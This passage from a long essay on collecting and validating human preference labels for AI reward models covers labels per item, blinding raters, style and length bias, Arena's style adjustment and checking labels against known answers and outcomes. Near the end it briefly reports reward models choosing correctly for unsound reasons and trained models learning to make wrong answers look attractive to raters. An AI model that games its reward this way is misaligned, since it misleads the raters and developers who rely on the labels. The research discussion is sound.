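Wrong labels shrink the better judge's measured lead but don't reverse it, and the extra pairs more than make up for the loss. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from real ratings. Rankings of systems were consistently more stable when people rated a set of documents once than when they rated half as many documents twice.

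Dorner and Hardt note some exceptions. One is when label errors favour the worse classifier. If human raters and the worse AI judge both favour headings, collecting more single labels will make the wrong result look more certain. Another is when new items are expensive. In the example above, three labels per pair becomes the better choice once preparing a new pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as labelling it. Preparation could easily cost more than that if a housing adviser has to find a real notice, remove the names and check the law.

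Other research recommends far more raters per item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between two models using data on matters such as toxicity and offensiveness. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer in total were enough to detect a difference on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten labels per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) advises adding items to test whether a model matches the majority, and adding raters to test whether it matches the range of opinion.

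The two lines of research are partly about different questions. Dorner and Hardt's classifiers give one answer per item. In the simulations by Pandita and colleagues, each model gives as many answers per item as there are raters, so adding raters reduces noise in the models' results as well as in the human labels. And if 60% of people find a comment offensive, you can't tell from a single label whether a model predicted that percentage.

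The number of different raters also matters. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated some of these simulations while keeping track of who rated what. In one dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the simulation ignored the batches, 500 labels were enough to detect a difference in accuracy, but the smallest sufficient number rose to 2,500 when it kept them together, because one unusually severe rater affects a whole batch. The best number of labels per comment was one in both cases. In a test of speech generators for Indian languages, *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) found that rankings became stable with about 100 to 200 raters. So a team that collects one label per item should still spread the items over many raters.

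Even 3,000 labels may be too few. If the two AI judges in the example differed by one point instead of three, the better one would score higher less than 70% of the time with that many labels. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) concludes that many comparisons of generative models have this problem, and that an inconclusive result often means the evaluation was too small to show a difference.

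A team that collects only one label per item can't measure agreement. A reasonable compromise would be to label 2,700 pairs and get a second label on 300 of them. The second labels would use 10% of a 3,000-label budget and give a fair estimate of reliability.

### Spending them on training

Developers usually collect one label per comparison for training. *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, picked one of four labels at random to imitate this practice. A reward model can tolerate some wrong labels because it learns from many similar pairs. If one rater misses a wrong date in a summary, the labels on other summaries with wrong dates can outweigh the mistake, unless most raters miss wrong dates.

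The older research on training classifiers mostly supports this. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) found that classifiers were often more accurate when trained on more items with one noisy label each, but that relabelling was sometimes extremely important, depending on the type of classifier, worker accuracy and the budget. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study in which single labels were better for fine-tuning language models, and a 2008 study in which many labels per item were better for some simpler classifiers when the labels were very noisy.

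Recent work gives only indirect evidence about preference labels. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) trained search models and found that a fixed number of labels gave better results when spread over more queries, but these were labels on different passages, not repeat labels on the same one. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) studied repeat labels on three collections of emotion labels, but measured how well they predicted the views of a full panel of raters. The second additional vote on an item improved the predictions only about a third as much as the first. Spreading the labels across items was better at all 15 budgets and settings tested, and significantly better at 14 of them.

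Other projects have put quality first. *HPSv3* (2025), which trained a model of image preferences, collected 9 to 19 judgements on each pair in its main labelling effort and used only pairs with very high agreement. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), developers added 12 million unchecked preference pairs to a smaller starting set and saw almost no improvement in their reward model. After people and AI models had checked and corrected the data, 290,000 pairs were enough to train a model that beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. This is strong evidence against collecting careless labels in bulk, but weaker evidence for labelling everything three times, because the checking involved much more than repeat votes.

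The right balance may change with the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) trained models on five classification tasks, with good labels costing $1 and weak ones 10 cents. It was best to buy only weak labels with $64 or less, and only good ones with more than $1,024. At some budgets in between, a mixture was best. A small project could therefore start with one label per pair, then pay for a second label on the pairs where its reward model and its raters disagree.

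### AI suggestions and confidence

Some teams show raters an AI model's verdict before the raters give their own. The UK AISI agenda asks whether people tend to ignore such help or follow it uncritically. Following it uncritically would be a problem even if it made no individual rater less accurate.

Suppose each rater working alone is right 80% of the time, and so is the AI. When the AI's verdict is on the screen, each rater accepts it without checking 60% of the time and otherwise judges as before.

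| | Without the suggestion | With the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 90% | 83% |

If all three raters saw the AI's suggestion before choosing, they would all be exposed to its mistakes, and the team would lose most of the benefit of hiring three people. Agreement would also rise, which the team might take as a sign that the suggestion had helped. A safer procedure is to record each rater's own choice, then show the suggestion and record any change. The team can then use the AI to prompt raters to recheck the date and still have independent labels.

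Another question on the agenda is whether developers could train better models by giving more weight to labels that raters are confident about. They could give less weight to a rater's unsure choices, or to all of a rater's choices if that person's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Strength of preference is no substitute for confidence, since a rater can be certain that A is only slightly better than B.

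Suppose one rater is 90% sure that A is better, and two others are each 60% sure that B is better. If their confidence is accurate and their mistakes are independent, the odds in favour of A are 9 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 4 to 1, so the combined label should be A. But if the first rater is right only 60% of the time when claiming to be 90% sure, the odds in favour of A fall to 2 to 3, and the label should be B. The team can check how accurate a rater's confidence is only by using pairs with known answers.

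## Hiding who or what produced a response

A rater who knows which company's model wrote a response may judge the company as well as the text. Blinding, which means hiding information that shouldn't affect the judgement, removes bias that comes from knowing the source, such as a belief that a famous model is rarely wrong, but it can't remove bias that comes from the response itself, such as a tendency to be impressed by headings.

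Employers have tried blinding in real hiring, mainly to prevent discrimination. The results are more mixed than its reputation suggests.

### Auditions behind a screen

In the 1970s and 1980s, most major American orchestras began putting a screen between the player and the jury at auditions. Some also rolled out a carpet so that footsteps wouldn't reveal the player's sex. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, studied audition records from eight orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians, to find out whether the screen helped women.

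In the simplest comparison, women did slightly worse relative to men in completely blind auditions than in others. Goldin and Rouse suspected, but couldn't confirm, that blind auditions had attracted more women, including some weaker players, so they looked at musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen. The table shows how often these musicians got through each round or, in the final, won.

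| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (no semifinal) | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% |

The paper's best-known claim is that the screen made women 50% more likely to advance from certain preliminary rounds. That figure probably comes from the first row, since 28.6 is 48% more than 19.3. The paper also claims a severalfold increase in the final, but this is based on only four wins by women in 17 attempts with the screen and two in 23 without it.

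Goldin and Rouse then adjusted for the year, the instrument and other differences. Relative to men, the screen raised women's chances by 11 percentage points in these preliminaries and 33 points in finals, and lowered them by 24 points in semifinals. All three estimates are very imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about −2 to 24, −2 to 69 and −50 to 3, which all include zero. Goldin and Rouse acknowledge that some results are not statistically significant and that the semifinals go the other way. They suggest that juries who could see the players may have deliberately advanced women at that stage.

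Critics noticed these problems long after the study had become famous. *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination* points out that the only p-value below .05 in the main table, .042, rises to about .33 after a correction for eight tests. According to The Japan Times' *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019), the statistician Andrew Gelman couldn't work out where the 50% came from, and Goldin replied that it came from people who had auditioned both ways. Reason reports that Gelman also objected to making a big deal of estimates with such large standard errors.

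The criticism is fair, particularly of people who quoted the 50% without its uncertainty. But a noisy estimate doesn't show that the screen had no effect, and later studies have found effects. *Orchestrating Even More Impartiality* (Fang and O'Flaherty, 2020) reports that orchestras also hired more Asian musicians after introducing blind auditions. *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities* (Parodi, Périvier and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,339 performances from the later rounds of competitions at 13 French orchestras, and allows the effect of the screen to depend on how many women normally play the instrument. The next table shows a woman's odds of getting through a round divided by a man's, calculated from that paper's estimates.

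| Women among the instrument's players | Screen | No screen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2.0 |

On each kind of instrument, the sex that was rarer among its players did better behind a screen. Parodi and colleagues think this is because only the most able and determined people persist with an instrument that others consider wrong for them. When juries could see the players, they favoured the more common sex. This helped women on some instruments and hurt them on others, so a study that averaged over all instruments could find that the screen made no difference to women.

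A labelling team could make the same mistake when it tests whether model names affect its raters. If a model is known for good code and dull prose, showing its name might raise its ratings on programming questions and lower them on stories, so the team should check each kind of prompt separately.

### Anonymous applications

Hiding names on job applications has sometimes hurt the people it was supposed to help. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, evaluated a programme run by the French public employment service. Firms chose whether to take part, and the researchers randomly assigned those that did to receive résumés with or without names. Those that received them without names were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

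Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations. One is that employers that volunteer for the programme may already treat minority candidates well, in which case anonymity mostly takes away an advantage. The other is that a name can change how a recruiter interprets the rest of the résumé. Recruiters who know that a candidate belongs to a minority may be more forgiving of a weakness such as a long gap between jobs.

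Suppose 60% of majority applicants with a year-long gap would do the job badly, but only 30% of minority applicants with the same gap would, because discrimination kept many good ones out of work. A quarter of the applicants with gaps belong to the minority. A recruiter who knows this and can see names will estimate the risk for a minority applicant at 30%. Without names, the best estimate for anyone with a gap is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30%, or 52.5%. Anonymity makes the recruiter treat everyone with a gap alike, but it also leads the recruiter to overestimate the risk for minority applicants.

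An Australian government experiment had a similar result. More than 2,000 public-service managers chose recruits from randomly assigned résumés, according to The Music Salon's (2019) account of "Going Blind to See More Clearly" (2017). Managers were about 3% more likely to shortlist women when they could see who the candidates were, so hiding identities reduced women's chances. This trial and the orchestra study can both be right, because hiding identities removes favouritism towards either sex, though The Music Salon presents the trial as casting doubt on the orchestra study. The managers also knew they were taking part in an exercise, and might favour women less when filling a real job.

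Blinding may sometimes improve how people read. The Japan Times reports that the organisers of the Hubble Space Telescope removed identifying information from astronomers' proposals for using it. Women then became more likely than men to succeed, for the first time in the 18 years of records, and researchers from lesser-known institutions received more telescope time. Reviewers could no longer rely on a proposer's track record, so they had to examine the proposal in more depth. This before-and-after comparison was not an experiment, but the explanation is plausible and would be easy to test with labellers.

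The case for blinding is stronger in labelling than in hiring. An employer wants to predict years of work from a small sample, so an applicant's history can be useful evidence. A preference label only has to record how good one response is, and a correct date is correct whichever model wrote it. A model's reputation could still help a rater guess whether an uncheckable claim is true, but the label would then partly reflect what people already believed about the model. Any comparison of models based on such labels would also partly reflect those beliefs.

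### Model names and recognisable styles

Most projects that compare models hide the models' names from raters. Daynauth and Mars (2024) did this in *Aligning Model Evaluations with Human Preferences* when they tested small language models for a task-management app. Raters saw a prompt and two responses in random order, and chose the better one or "About the Same". Arena, the public leaderboard built on people's votes, reveals the names only after each vote.

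Raters also need to be blind to the source when people wrote some of the responses, as in some of Stiennon and colleagues' pairs. In a 2023 experiment, Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline had people rate persuasive writing by professionals and by AI. Raters who didn't know the source tended to prefer the AI's work. Ratings rose when raters learned that a human expert had written a text, but changed little when they learned that an AI had. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) swapped the labels on some texts, and raters still favoured whichever text was labelled as human. Swapping the labels separates their effect from any real difference between human and AI writing.

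Hiding the source works only if raters can't recognise it from the text. In the orchestra auditions that Goldin and Rouse studied, players had only five to ten minutes to perform short excerpts that the orchestra had chosen, which left little room for individual style. Musicians told them that jurors who tried to guess a player's identity were usually wrong. Goldin and Rouse contrast this with academic papers, whose reviewers can often identify an anonymous author from the writing, methods and citations.

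Model responses, like academic papers, can reveal who wrote them even when the name is removed. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right about 97% of the time. People are probably much worse at this, but a labeller who reads hundreds of responses a week may come to recognise a model by its usual opening phrase or frequent use of bullet points. This matters most when raters have a stake in the result. For example, an employee who recognises their own company's model on a public leaderboard could vote for it every time.

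A team can test its blinding by occasionally asking raters, after they have recorded a label, which of two models wrote the response. A rater who was only guessing would get at least 60 out of 100 right about 3% of the time, so a score that high suggests the rater can often recognize the source. The labels may still be unbiased, since raters may know the source without caring about it. To check for bias, the team could compare choices on pairs where the rater guessed correctly with choices on other pairs, though the first group may also contain more typical examples of each model's writing.

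Software can easily replace the name of a model or its developer in a response with a neutral word. Rewriting every response in one house style would hide more clues to its source, but it could also introduce errors or delete a useful warning, and raters would then be judging the rewriter's work.

### Length, formatting and tone

Daynauth and Mars hid the model names and randomised the order, but still found that models with longer responses tended to rank higher. Neither precaution could have prevented this, because length is part of the response. Blinding cannot hide headings or a confident tone for the same reason.

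However, the longer responses may have been better, so the finding doesn't prove that raters were biased. Many of the prompts asked for encouraging messages to the app's users, where an extra sentence could be welcome. To separate length from quality, a team would need to vary one while keeping the other fixed.

Daynauth and Mars instead adjusted an AI judge to bring its rankings closer to people's. On one task, the correlation between the two rankings rose from −.27 to .45. But the adjustment used the human win rates, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. And if people were wrong to prefer longer responses, the adjustment made the AI judge repeat their mistake.

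Tom Hosking and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of style in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They instructed models to write with more or less assertiveness, then asked people to mark the errors in the responses. Raters noticed fewer factual errors in assertive responses, even after adjusting for the number found by careful checking. Newer models may make fewer or less obvious mistakes than those tested, but the finding concerns how people read. A separate score for accuracy may therefore still reflect style. In the tenancy example, "You must leave by 31 May" may get less scrutiny than "The date appears to be 31 May", though the date is wrong in both.

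Formatting is easier to control than tone. A team can show every response as plain text, which removes bold type and headings but keeps the words. It shouldn't do this when the layout is part of the job, as it is for a table or a checklist that someone will print. The team can also have some raters judge the plain version and others the formatted one. If response B beats A only when raters can see its headings, the team knows that raters are responding to the headings and can decide whether they would also help a tenant.

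Having raters list the key facts before they read either response, as Tang and colleagues' annotators did, may help with all three features, because raters then have less need to judge a response's accuracy by how it sounds. Anchored scales may also help, since they reduced one kind of bias in interviews. However, a vague anchor such as "reads professionally" would reintroduce the bias.

### What raters were told and what they wrote

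A rater who prefers a response for its style may be following the guidelines. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues told raters to consider, in this order, whether a response followed the prompt's instructions, whether it was correct, how well it was formatted and how clear it was. They also told raters to prefer better formatting when the prompt didn't specify a format, and to choose the shorter response if two were otherwise tied.

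The guidelines for strength of preference were less strict about this order. Raters could record "much better" if one response was correct and the other wrong, or if the two differed greatly in readability and formatting. Reward model training then gave both kinds of label triple weight. A developer who wants correctness to come first should reserve the strongest label for substantive errors, or have raters record formatting separately.

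Wang and colleagues also had a language model classify 6,618 of the reasons raters wrote for their choices. Only 5.9% mentioned style, while 61.4% discussed correctness or completeness. The researchers took the low figure for style as evidence that their guidance had kept raters focused on substance.

The figure depends on a narrow definition of style, which covered qualities such as being friendly, engaging, persuasive or authoritative. Other categories included features that many people would also call style. Raters mentioned how well written a response was in 38.0% of reasons, how concise it was in 19.7%, and how well structured it was in 13.5%. They mentioned an authoritative tone in 0.3%.

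Even with a broader definition, written reasons can show only what raters noticed and chose to report. Someone who trusts response B because it sounds confident will probably write that B is "more accurate", and the classifier will count this as a reason about correctness. Raters who know they are supposed to focus on substance also have an incentive to give substantive reasons. Dana and colleagues found that interviewers thought they had learned something from random answers, which is a reason to be wary of relying on people's own accounts of what helped them judge.

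Changing the feature and seeing whether the choice changes is more informative. A team could take 200 pairs of responses, make a second version of each pair in which one response states the same facts more confidently, and show the two versions to different raters. Suppose raters choose that response 50% of the time in its original form and 58% in its confident form. Tone has then shifted the result by eight points, even if no rater mentions it. With one label on each version, random variation of about five points would be normal, so the team would want more labels before relying on an eight-point shift.

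### Adjusting rankings for style

Leaderboards can't control how models write, so some try to remove the effect of style afterwards. Arena introduced a method for this in 2024 and made it the default for its rankings in 2025. It adds measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model, including the difference in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. With length alone, the formula would be

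log-odds that a voter prefers B = (*b* − *a*) + *w* × (length of B − length of A) / (length of B + length of A)

Here *a* and *b* are the models' scores, and *w* is the advantage that voters give to length. The leaderboard estimates all of them together from the votes. If longer responses tend to win even after allowing for which models wrote them, *w* will be positive.

Suppose response B has 400 words, response A has 100, and *w* is 0.5. The difference in length divided by the total length is 300/500, or 0.6, so length adds 0.3 to the log-odds in B's favour. If voters prefer B 60% of the time, the log-odds are about 0.41. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.11, which lowers the preference for B to 53%.

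When Arena first applied the adjustment, length had by far the largest effect of the features it measured. The smaller models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. This suggests that style had accounted for part of some models' success with voters.

The adjustment treats length the same way whether it distracted raters or made the response better. If B is longer because it explains how to challenge the notice, a tenant may have good reason to prefer it, but the formula will still subtract part of that merit. The adjustment also doesn't correct for anything nobody has measured, so a model could still gain from sounding confident. Publishing the rankings with and without the adjustment is therefore more useful than publishing either alone. If a model ranks much higher without the adjustment, it is worth checking what its extra words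 contain.

Adjusting a ranking for response length doesn't correct the individual votes, so a reward model trained on them without a similar adjustment can still learn to prefer long responses.

### Context that raters need

The French experiment is a warning against hiding everything that could influence a rater, because some context changes which response is better. If the tenant had written earlier in the conversation, "I'm on a bus, I just need the date", Response A would be close to ideal. If the tenant had instead written, "I've never rented before and don't know what to do", a two-sentence summary would look less adequate, although B's wrong date would still be a serious fault. A rater who sees only the last message can't tell these cases apart.

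Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* saw the earlier turns of each conversation, up to 2,000 words. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use language-model tools. This rule is sensible because a search can lead a rater to the evidence, while a chatbot might just supply another opinion. Context can improve agreement between raters. HealthBench's physicians disagreed about twice as often when a conversation lacked information as when nothing was uncertain.

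To decide what to show labelers, a team can ask whether changing a piece of information should ever change the label if the response stays the same.

| Information | Hide or show | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name | Hide | The same words are equally useful from any model |
| Which response is from the newer version | Hide | Raters may expect an improvement |
| The landlord's notice | Show | Raters need it to check the date |
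| The tenant's earlier messages | Show | They explain what the summary is for |
| The day the tenant asked | Show | "You have three weeks left" may be right or wrong |
| The tenant's name | Usually hide | It rarely affects what a good summary contains |

The last row needs some judgement. A name might lead raters to assume that the tenant has poor English and to prefer a simpler response. If the tenant does have trouble reading English, the team should tell raters directly instead of leaving them to guess from a name.

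## What labels can be checked against

Rubrics, training and blinding all make raters more likely to judge what the team wants them to judge. To find out whether they do, the team has to compare their ratings with something else. Employers use job performance, but labelling has no obvious equivalent, so that row of the table in the first section was left open.

### How employers validate a selection method

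Suppose the tenants' advice line wants to know whether its interview predicts who will do the job well. It scores 200 applicants and, as far as it can, hires without regard to the scores. It also hides the scores from supervisors, who might otherwise rate advisers more favorably for having interviewed well. A year later the supervisors rate each adviser's work, and the advice line calculates the correlation between the interview scores and the ratings. A correlation near zero would be strong evidence that the interview doesn't predict job performance.

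*The validity of assessment centres for the prediction of supervisory performance ratings* combined 26 studies of assessment centres, where candidates work through a series of job-like exercises. Across 5,850 people, overall scores had a corrected correlation of .28 with supervisors' ratings (95% confidence interval .24 to .32). This is a precise estimate of how well the exercises predict supervisors' opinions, but those opinions may not match how well people do the job.

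### Supervisors' ratings as a criterion

Supervisors often disagree about how well an employee performs. *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) found an average correlation of .52 between different supervisors' ratings of the same employees' overall performance. Colleagues seemed to agree even less.

Researchers have long corrected validity estimates for unreliable ratings by using an interrater reliability of .52. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) put the average at .65, using 132 samples and a method that stops a few large studies from dominating the result. If interview scores correlate .30 with ratings, the corrected validity is .42 with the old figure and .37 with the new one. The paper also found lower agreement about managers (.57) than about other staff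 (.68), and recommends using a figure for the particular job instead of any overall average.

Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, object to using agreement between raters to measure reliability. Suppose one supervisor at the advice line listens to an adviser's calls and another reads the adviser's case notes. If the adviser is good on the phone and careless on paper, the two will disagree, though neither has made a mistake. The correlation between their ratings would then underestimate how reliable each supervisor is. It can also overestimate reliability, for example if both supervisors have heard the same unfair rumour.

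Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Reliability is not validity and validity is not reliability*, replied that correlations between raters do measure reliability. They argued that accepting the objection would mean rejecting standard measurement models for job ratings and other measures in the field. Murphy and DeShon's rejoinder, *Progress in psychometrics*, recommended generalizability theory, which separately estimates how much variation comes from employees, raters and particular combinations of the two. The breakdown of physicians' disagreement over HealthBench in an earlier section used this kind of analysis. Murphy and DeShon seem right that disagreement isn't all error, but a single correlation can't show how much of it is error.

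Averaging ratings from more supervisors may not help much. In *On putting the horse (raters and criteria) before the cart*, Wang, Myeong and Oswald (2024) discuss an estimate that differences between employees account for only 20% to 30% of the variance in ratings. They cite one study in which using several raters raised the share only from 25% to 30%. They add that averaging treats each rater's own observations as random error, even though one supervisor may have seen something the others missed.

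Some psychologists would give up on ratings altogether. *Getting Rid of Performance Ratings* (Adler, Campion and colleagues, 2016) presents both sides of a debate held after companies such as Adobe and Gap had dropped annual ratings. Kevin Murphy (of Murphy and DeShon) and two others argued for abolishing them. They said that decades of work on rating scales and rater training had brought little improvement in workplaces, perhaps because supervisors can rate accurately but don't want to. High ratings keep staff happy and make the supervisor look good, and few organisations reward accuracy. If nearly everyone gets a high rating, the ratings are of little use for validating a selection test.

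Their opponents replied that managers will judge people anyway, and that without ratings they would do so with less evidence and no common standard. This is a good argument for keeping some record of performance, but it doesn't make the existing records accurate. Labellers have less reason than managers to be deliberately generous, since they aren't rating people they work with.

A supervisor's rating has faults, but it usually comes from someone who has watched the employee do the job. An employer can therefore compare interview scores with these ratings and find that the interview predicts job performance poorly.

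### Labels as their own answer key

Developers rarely check preference labels against an independent measure, because they usually treat the labels as the correct answers. To test a reward model, a developer sets aside some labels during training and counts how often the model scores the response that raters chose higher than the one they rejected. If the same raters produced both sets of labels, this test shows only how well the model predicts those raters' choices.

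Suppose a developer holds back 1,000 pairs of tenancy summaries. In each pair, one summary has the right date and the other has the wrong one. Raters choose the summary with the right date 600 times and a more attractive summary with the wrong date 400 times.

| Reward model | Agrees with the held-back labels | Prefers the right date |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the raters perfectly | 100% | 60% |
| Always prefers the right date | 60% | 100% |

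A developer who used held-back labels to choose between these models would pick the wrong one, and a larger test set would only make the developer more confident in that choice.

High reliability doesn't show that labels measure what they are meant to measure. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared ways of placing advertisements in a model's responses. The researchers repeatedly split the data in half at random and estimated preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates had a reliability of about .97, which the researchers correctly describe as evidence that the overall result is reproducible. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the field has focused on processing feedback before establishing what the feedback measures, and they recommend building validity checks into preference datasets.

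### Pairs with a known answer

The hidden check items used to test individual raters are also the most direct way to measure the accuracy of the labels as a whole. If raters choose correctly on 150 of 200 such pairs, their accuracy is about 75%, give or take six points. Unlike agreement between raters, this figure would fall if everyone made the same mistake.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind for reward models, with 1,865 prompts. For most of them, a reward model has to score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing yields 25%. Some prompts include an instruction that a program can check, such as answering without the letter "u". Others, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. For these, a reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, without strongly preferring one correct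 answer to another.

The best reward model tested averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions. A breakdown like this would also help a labelling team, because raters might catch nearly every rude response but miss a third of the wrong dates.

Some of the answers used to check labels are uncertain. For factual questions, Malik and colleagues accepted a response as accurate or inaccurate when two language models independently agreed, and then spot-checked the results. Two models can make the same mistake, just as two raters can. Malik and colleagues also produced some of the errors by telling a model to make subtle mistakes, which raters may find easier or harder to spot than those models make on their own. A labelling team should therefore take some of its test pairs from real mistakes that advisers have found.

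### An outside panel of experts

A team can't use known answers to check labels on matters of taste, such as whether a worried tenant needs two sentences or a page. It can instead compare those labels with the judgments of experts who had no part in the labelling, much as laboratory studies of rater training did. Adler and colleagues report the argument that measuring accuracy this way is prohibitively difficult in real workplaces. Labelling is much closer to the laboratory, since an expert can read the same two responses the rater read.

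*From Text to Insight* (2026), published in *Personnel Psychology*, compared ratings by people and AI models with the consensus of outside expert panels. Across two studies, human raters and five models, including GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, evaluated 744 pieces of written work. The best AI ratings correlated .62 with the experts' consensus, and the combined human ratings correlated .50. By the formula used earlier for interviews, if two pieces differ in quality, the best AI would put them in the experts' order about 71% of the time, and the combined human raters would do so about 67% of the time.

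With an outside standard, the AI models could score higher than the human raters. In the 2024 version of the study, Li, Zhou and Xu tested only GPT-4 and reported that its combined ratings correlated strongly with combined human ratings. If human ratings are the standard, an AI judge scores lower for detecting something that all the human raters missed.

The .62 is the highest of several results, so it probably slightly overstates how well AI judges perform, although newer models may well do better. It could also partly reflect a shared tendency of the experts and the models to overrate polished prose. Expert judgments are still ratings, and they don't measure whether a report led to a good decision.

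The study also found that newer models showed very little halo effect, while GPT-4 was more vulnerable to it. This finding needs some caution because halo is hard to measure. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, estimated halo as the correlation left between scores on different qualities after allowing for each essay's overall standard. For the same human raters, the estimates ranged from .00 to .26 when the researchers analysed people alone, and from .36 to .59 when they analysed people and AI judges together. They concluded that halo figures can't be compared across studies with different scales or methods, which ruled out one of their own planned comparisons.

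A panel of housing advisers could judge whether response C, which told the tenant that the landlord's notice was too short to be valid, was the best summary or a dangerous one. They would be less reliable judges of whether a tenant could understand it, because an adviser who already knows what a notice period is may overlook that a summary never explains the term.

### What happened to the tenant

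The closest match to job performance is the tenant's later experience, such as whether they knew when to leave, got advice in time, and kept their deposit. Outcomes like these can reveal mistakes that both raters and experts missed. Similarly, in the experiment with model-written plans, people's answers showed which plans helped when their preferences did not.

But many things besides the summary affect an outcome. A tenant with savings and help from family may move out on time after reading a bad summary. Tenants who lose their homes may also be the hardest to contact a month later, which would make bad summaries look better than they were. Each tenant normally sees only one response, so nobody learns what would have happened with the other, just as an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed.

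Assigning responses at random would deal with some of this, but it takes a lot of people. Suppose 4% of tenants miss the deadline after a good summary and 10% after a bad one. A team would need about 280 tenants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The team also couldn't ethically give anyone a summary it knew was wrong. To avoid putting anyone's home at risk, it could give volunteers an invented notice and ask what they would do, though their answers would be weaker evidence than what real tenants do.

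A thumbs-up at the end of the conversation is just another preference label and can't replace a later check of the date, because the tenant gives it before finding out whether the date was right.

### The model trained on the labels

Developers collect labels to improve models, so they could judge the labels by how well the resulting model performs. But because full training runs are expensive, developers often first test the accuracy of the reward model trained on the labels, and assume that a more accurate reward model will train a better model. Recent research suggests that whether it does depends on how developers use the reward model.

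Malik and colleagues tried 113 reward models in best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses (here 16) and the reward model picks one. Accuracy on their test correlated .87 with the quality of the chosen responses. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Very inaccurate reward models gave worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different model family than the model being trained. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

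Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give part of the explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. A reward model that gives good summaries 0.51 and bad ones 0.50 always ranks them correctly, but it barely pushes the model being trained towards the good ones. Razin and colleagues proved that training is slow when the scores of the model's likely responses have low variance, however accurate the reward model is. Best-of-N sampling doesn't have this problem, because it only picks the response with the highest score.

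In their experiment, a perfectly accurate reward model with closely bunched scores improved a small language model more slowly than reward models that ranked only about two thirds of its responses correctly. "Perfectly accurate" means only that the reward model agreed with another reward model, which stood in for human preferences. The result also applies to fairly short training; with longer training, the gains from a less accurate reward model levelled off sooner and could reverse.

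A reward model can also pick the right response for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. In its illustration, someone says a presentation went terribly, and the reward model correctly prefers the kinder reply, but does so because that reply has bullet points. The researchers trained copies of the same language model with two reward models of nearly equal accuracy.

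| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Correct choices with unsound reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Quality of the trained model | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs, so the developer of the failing model would have needed separate tests to see that anything was wrong. Across all the reward models used for training, the reward model's accuracy correlated only .22 to .38 with the quality of the trained model, depending on the test set. When a choice counted as correct only if the reasons for it were also sound, the correlation rose to between .92 and .96.

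Those correlations come from a handful of reward models, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to give better reasons. The reward models' accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged only from about 73% to 76%, and a range that narrow would weaken almost any correlation, as it does when an employer studies only the people it hired. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, supplied the standard for sound reasons. The contrast between the two training runs is more persuasive evidence. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test predicts trained models' quality much better than other benchmarks do, so choosing a better test may close part of the gap.

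A disappointing model therefore doesn't prove that the labels were bad. The reward model's scores may have been too close together, or it may have come from the wrong model family. It would be fairer to train two models in exactly the same way on different sets of labels, then measure their quality against known answers or outcomes. Asking the original raters which model they prefer would again rely on the judgment being checked. Those raters may also approve of wrong answers that the model has learned to make attractive, as a later section discusses.

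### A validation study for the tenancy notice

A labelling team could copy the employer's method without waiting a year. Its ordinary labels would take the place of the interview scores, and what readers understand from each summary would take the place of job performance.

1. Collect 200 notices with the names removed. Housing advisers read each one and write down whether the tenancy is ending, when the tenant really has to leave, and what to do first. They do this before anyone has seen a summary.
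2. Have the model write two summaries of each notice, and call them A and B at random. Keep every pair, including those that raters find difficult.
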